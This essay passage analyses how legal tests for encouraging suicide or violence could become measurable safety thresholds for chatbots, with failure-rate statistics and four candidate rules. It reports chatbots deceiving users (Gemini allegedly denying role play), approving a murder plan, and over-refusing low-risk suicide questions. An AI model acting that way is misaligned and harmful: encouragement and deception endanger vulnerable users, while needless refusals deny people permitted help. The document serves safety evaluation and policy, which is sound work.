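Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Death or serious injury would plainly be significant harm, and the harm doesn't have to be imminent. Nor does it have to be intended, according to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation.

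The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* use the example of a general-purpose chatbot that manipulates or deceives its users. The company behind it is expected to build in safeguards before release, as far as the harm is foreseeable and the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. Under the guidelines, laboratory research on how people respond to deceptive AI remains lawful despite the ban.

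The third condition resembles factual causation, but the Commission has softened it somewhat. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the causal link between the technique and the distorted behaviour only has to be plausible or reasonably likely.

The first condition is a bigger obstacle. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that he was not in a role play, and a regulator could well call that deceptive. But the reply Chail reportedly received, "That's very wise", uses no technique. It simply approves of a murder plan, which may be lawful under Article 5(1)(a).

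### Turning legal tests into measurements

A developer that wants to catch both replies can use the elements of the encouragement and incitement offences and look for a measurable proxy for each.

| Legal element | What a developer could measure | Where the translation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of encouraging | Share of replies that could encourage the act, in the opinion of a reader who has seen the whole conversation so far | Readers disagree about sympathetic replies |
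| Intention | Whether the model keeps pressing towards the act after the user hesitates or changes the subject | Misses a model that merely agrees, and a single approving reply |
| Likelihood | Change in beliefs or behaviour compared with a baseline | Nobody can ethically measure it for suicide or violence |
| Imminence | Replies to a simulated user in acute crisis | Ignores the months before the crisis |
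| Known vulnerability | How replies change after the user gives a warning sign | Misses users who give no sign, and the change may be for the worse |
| Recklessness | Release despite results above a limit set in advance | The old model may be worse, and a company that tests less looks better |

Intention is the hardest legal element to apply to a model. A developer could have a simulated user talk about dying for ten messages and then write that he isn't sure any more. A model that urges him to go through with it is behaving as Michelle Carter did, and an observer would say it had a purpose. A model that agreed with him for ten messages and now agrees with his doubts is only following him. If the test required a consistent direction for a failure, this model would pass, although its first ten replies might have led a real user to kill himself. Consistent direction is therefore a useful sign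 of especially bad behavior, but a developer shouldn't require it before counting a reply as a failure.

To test how a model responds to known vulnerability, a developer can run the same conversation twice with one sentence changed. For example, a father asks for help with letters to his children. In one version he is leaving for six months at sea, and in the other he has said that he won't be alive by Friday. If the model writes the same warm letters in both, it is ignoring the sign of vulnerability. Different responses don't prove that the model responded well, because it might have refused coldly and ended the chat.

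The imminence requirement narrows liability in American law, but for a developer the crisis is only one of several situations to test, and a model that passes that test can still fail for what it wrote in the previous three months. A prosecutor using the UN's Rabat Plan has to show that every factor is met, but a developer can act before its model fails every row of the table.

Recklessness applies to the company, not to the AI system's words. Judging it also requires a limit that the company set before it saw the results. Otherwise, managers can always decide afterwards that the results were acceptable.

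### How many clean conversations are enough

If a developer decides that its model may encourage self-harm in at most 1 of every 10,000 conversations with people at risk, it can test this with simulated users. Suppose it runs *n* conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The developer can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate for which this chance is less than 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3, so the developer can rule out rates above about 3/*n*. For a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

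At a million at-risk conversations a week, a model exactly at the ceiling would still fail 100 times a week, or about 5,200 times a year. A million is a realistic figure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 900 million people a week. If 0.15 per cent of them show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, that is 1.35 million people.

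Good models can also easily fail the test. A model that fails once in 20,000 conversations has half the failure rate the ceiling allows, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. If a model fails no more than four times in 100,000 conversations, developers can also be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

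| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 30,000 | Chance of four or fewer in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 55% | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | Over 99% |

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. If a developer writes 300 scenarios and runs each 100 times, the 30,000 runs may provide far less evidence than 30,000 independent conversations would. If every repetition of a scenario came out the same way, the test would provide only as much evidence as 300 conversations, and a clean result would put the rate below 3/300, or 1 in 100.

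It also assumes that the automated judge never misses a failure. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of failures, the developer needs about 37,500 clean conversations. False alarms mainly add work. A judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations will produce about 300 false alarms in 30,000, and someone has to read them all.

The developer must also decide what counts as one trial. If the ceiling applies to each reply rather than each conversation, a conversation with 200 replies has about a 2 per cent chance of containing a failure, and nearly 20,000 in a million such conversations would contain one. A limit per reply would therefore be much too lenient for people who, like Chail, talk to chatbots most.

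Even a perfect count applies only to the simulated users. It also needs what the EU code calls external validity, meaning that results in a test are a good guide to behaviour outside it. A developer could meet any ceiling by choosing easy conversations, so someone independent should choose the scenarios, and the developer should not see them while training the model.

### Four candidate thresholds

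#### Any encouragement at all

The simplest rule is that a model fails if it encourages suicide or violence even once. English law treats human speakers this way, since a single message can be enough for an offence. Under this rule, a company does not have to state how many such cases it would accept, and an outsider can show that a model has failed with one authentic transcript.

No finite test can show that a failure never happens. After 30,000 clean conversations, the true rate could still be anything from zero to 1 in 10,000, and at the scale of ChatGPT almost any of those rates will produce a failure within weeks. A rule that allowed no failures would either keep every general-purpose chatbot off the market or go unenforced, and it would favour companies that looked less carefully for failures.

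A confirmed case of encouragement is a much better reason to investigate an AI system than to withdraw it. British hospitals classify operations on the wrong part of the body as "never events". These still happen, but each one leads to an inquiry rather than the hospital's closure. A developer could likewise find the cause of each confirmed case, fix it and add the conversation to its future tests.

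#### A maximum rate

A developer can meet a ceiling such as 1 in 10,000, and a regulator can check whether it has. People can also use the ceiling to compare companies. Setting one is more honest than pretending that no failures will happen.

The obvious objection is that the choice of 10,000 over 5,000 or a million is arbitrary. A fixed rate also allows more failures as a service grows. At this ceiling, an app with 1,000 at-risk conversations a week would have about one failure every ten weeks, while a service with a million would have 100 a week. A regulator could limit the expected number of failures instead. If it allowed the larger service 10 a week, the ceiling would fall to 1 in 100,000, and the developer would need to test about 300,000 conversations without a failure. That is expensive, but a company with so many users can probably afford it.

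A failure rate also gives equal weight to a vague remark that death can be a release and a direct instruction to carry out a suicide plan tonight. The judges in these tests are poor at grading how forceful a reply is, so a developer would need people to read the failures and report the worst separately.

It is hard to tell how far current models are from such a ceiling. OpenAI's October 2025 update still fell short of the company's standard in 9 per cent of difficult tests involving suicide, but a reply can fall short without encouraging suicide. OpenAI did not publish the share of replies that encouraged it, which is the figure needed for comparison with the ceiling.

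#### More influence than a skilled human

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much a model can change people. A more precise version would apply only when a model persuades better than a skilled human. People already face advertisers, preachers and charismatic friends, and the law generally treats adults as able to cope with them. On this view, a chatbot creates a new danger only when it persuades better than anyone its users are likely to meet. A limit based on influence would also not apply to a model that writes a crude slogan nobody believes.

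In political discussion, however, models have already beaten champion debaters, so by that measure the industry has passed the threshold. Nobody can safely run the same contest on whether someone should die, so a developer would have to guess how persuasive a model would be on that question from results on topics such as tax or charity.

Persuasive skill is also the wrong basis for a threshold. Criminal law does not excuse a speaker because other people would have been more convincing. Tyler Webb relied more on persistence and his listener's despair than on eloquence. A mediocre persuader that is available all night and talks to a million people at risk could do more harm than a brilliant one that talks to only a few.

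A cap on influence would also penalise a model that is unusually good at persuading people to do harmless things, such as calling a relative. It makes sense to test a very persuasive model more thoroughly for what it encourages, but its persuasiveness is a bad reason to keep it from the public.

#### No improvement after notice

Under this rule, a developer is at fault if it learns that its model encourages harm and the problem persists. Of the four rules, this is the closest to recklessness and to the fault element in the US GUARD Act. It doesn't require anyone to agree on an acceptable number of failures, and a company that finds a problem and fixes it is not at fault.

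Companies have already been warned. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry* describes a joint letter that dozens of state attorneys general sent to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other developers after a series of suicides and violent incidents. The letter asked for independent audits and safeguards against "delusional outputs". Companies also appear able to improve quickly. OpenAI's October 2025 update raised the share of acceptable replies to prompts about psychosis from 27 to 92 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

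Those figures also show a weakness in the rule, since a company that starts at 27 per cent can improve enormously and still be worse than a rival that was careful from the beginning. The rule also does nothing for the first people harmed. Managers may prefer not to receive notice, so the rule needs to be paired with a duty to test.

Improvement is also hard to prove. To have the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 235,000 conversations with each version. It needs far fewer if it tests especially difficult situations. If the old version fails in 10 per cent of them, about 430 conversations with each version are enough to detect a fall to 5 per cent. But a model can learn the answers to those 430 situations without becoming safer elsewhere, so the developer should keep some of them out of training.

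### The cost of an over-cautious chatbot

Each of these thresholds rewards a model for saying less. The easiest way to pass is to show a hotline number and refuse to continue whenever someone mentions death. Such a model would almost never encourage suicide, but it would also turn away people who benefit from talking.

Some evidence suggests that users do benefit. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, the app that Chail used. Thirty volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey reached only people who had chosen to use the app, and nobody can check what they would otherwise have done, so it is weak evidence of how many lives the app saved. But the chat logs collected by Moore and colleagues have the opposite bias, since they came from people who had been harmed. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a supportive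 space for processing feelings, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

There is also evidence of excessive caution. In a 2025 study, Ryan McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Gemini often declined to answer even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics. A student can look up statistics elsewhere, but a refusal may be more serious for someone who has told nobody else how they feel. However, good trials comparing a hotline message with a continued conversation are hard to find.

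In an invented example, a stricter model prevents 90 of the 100 weekly failures but cuts short 100,000 of the million conversations with people at risk. If 1 in 10 of the encouraging replies it prevents would have led to serious harm, it prevents nine cases of serious harm a week. It would do more harm than good if more than nine of the 100,000 people whose conversations it cut short, or about 1 in 11,000, came to serious harm as a result. Nobody knows the real figures, but even a small risk to each of these people can outweigh the benefit of caution.

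California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, takes a fairly mild precautionary approach. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots in the state must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, including referrals to a crisis service for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

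The case for the law is that a referral imposes little burden. A novelist can ignore it in a few seconds, some people in danger will call, and the chatbot can keep talking afterwards. But the number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. A high count could mean that many users are in crisis or that the software reacts to every mention of death. Each referral that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would look like a success in California's reports. The state would learn more if companies also had to report what the chatbot wrote next.

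Developers have options between refusing and continuing the conversation unchanged. OpenAI says it sends sensitive conversations to safer models, so a test has to cover the whole service, not just the model users think they are talking to. In February it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. That could bring another person into a private conversation without involving the police, if the user has somebody to name.

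A developer can also set a second ceiling, for needless refusals. It would have the model talk to simulated hospice nurses, thriller writers, grieving widows, and people who are unhappy but in no danger, and count how often it refuses or gives a scripted reply. This ceiling can be much higher, because a needless refusal is usually less serious than an encouraging reply. If the developer accepts a rate of one in 50, the same formula requires only about 150 conversations with no such failures, which adds little to the 30,000 already run to test for encouraging replies.
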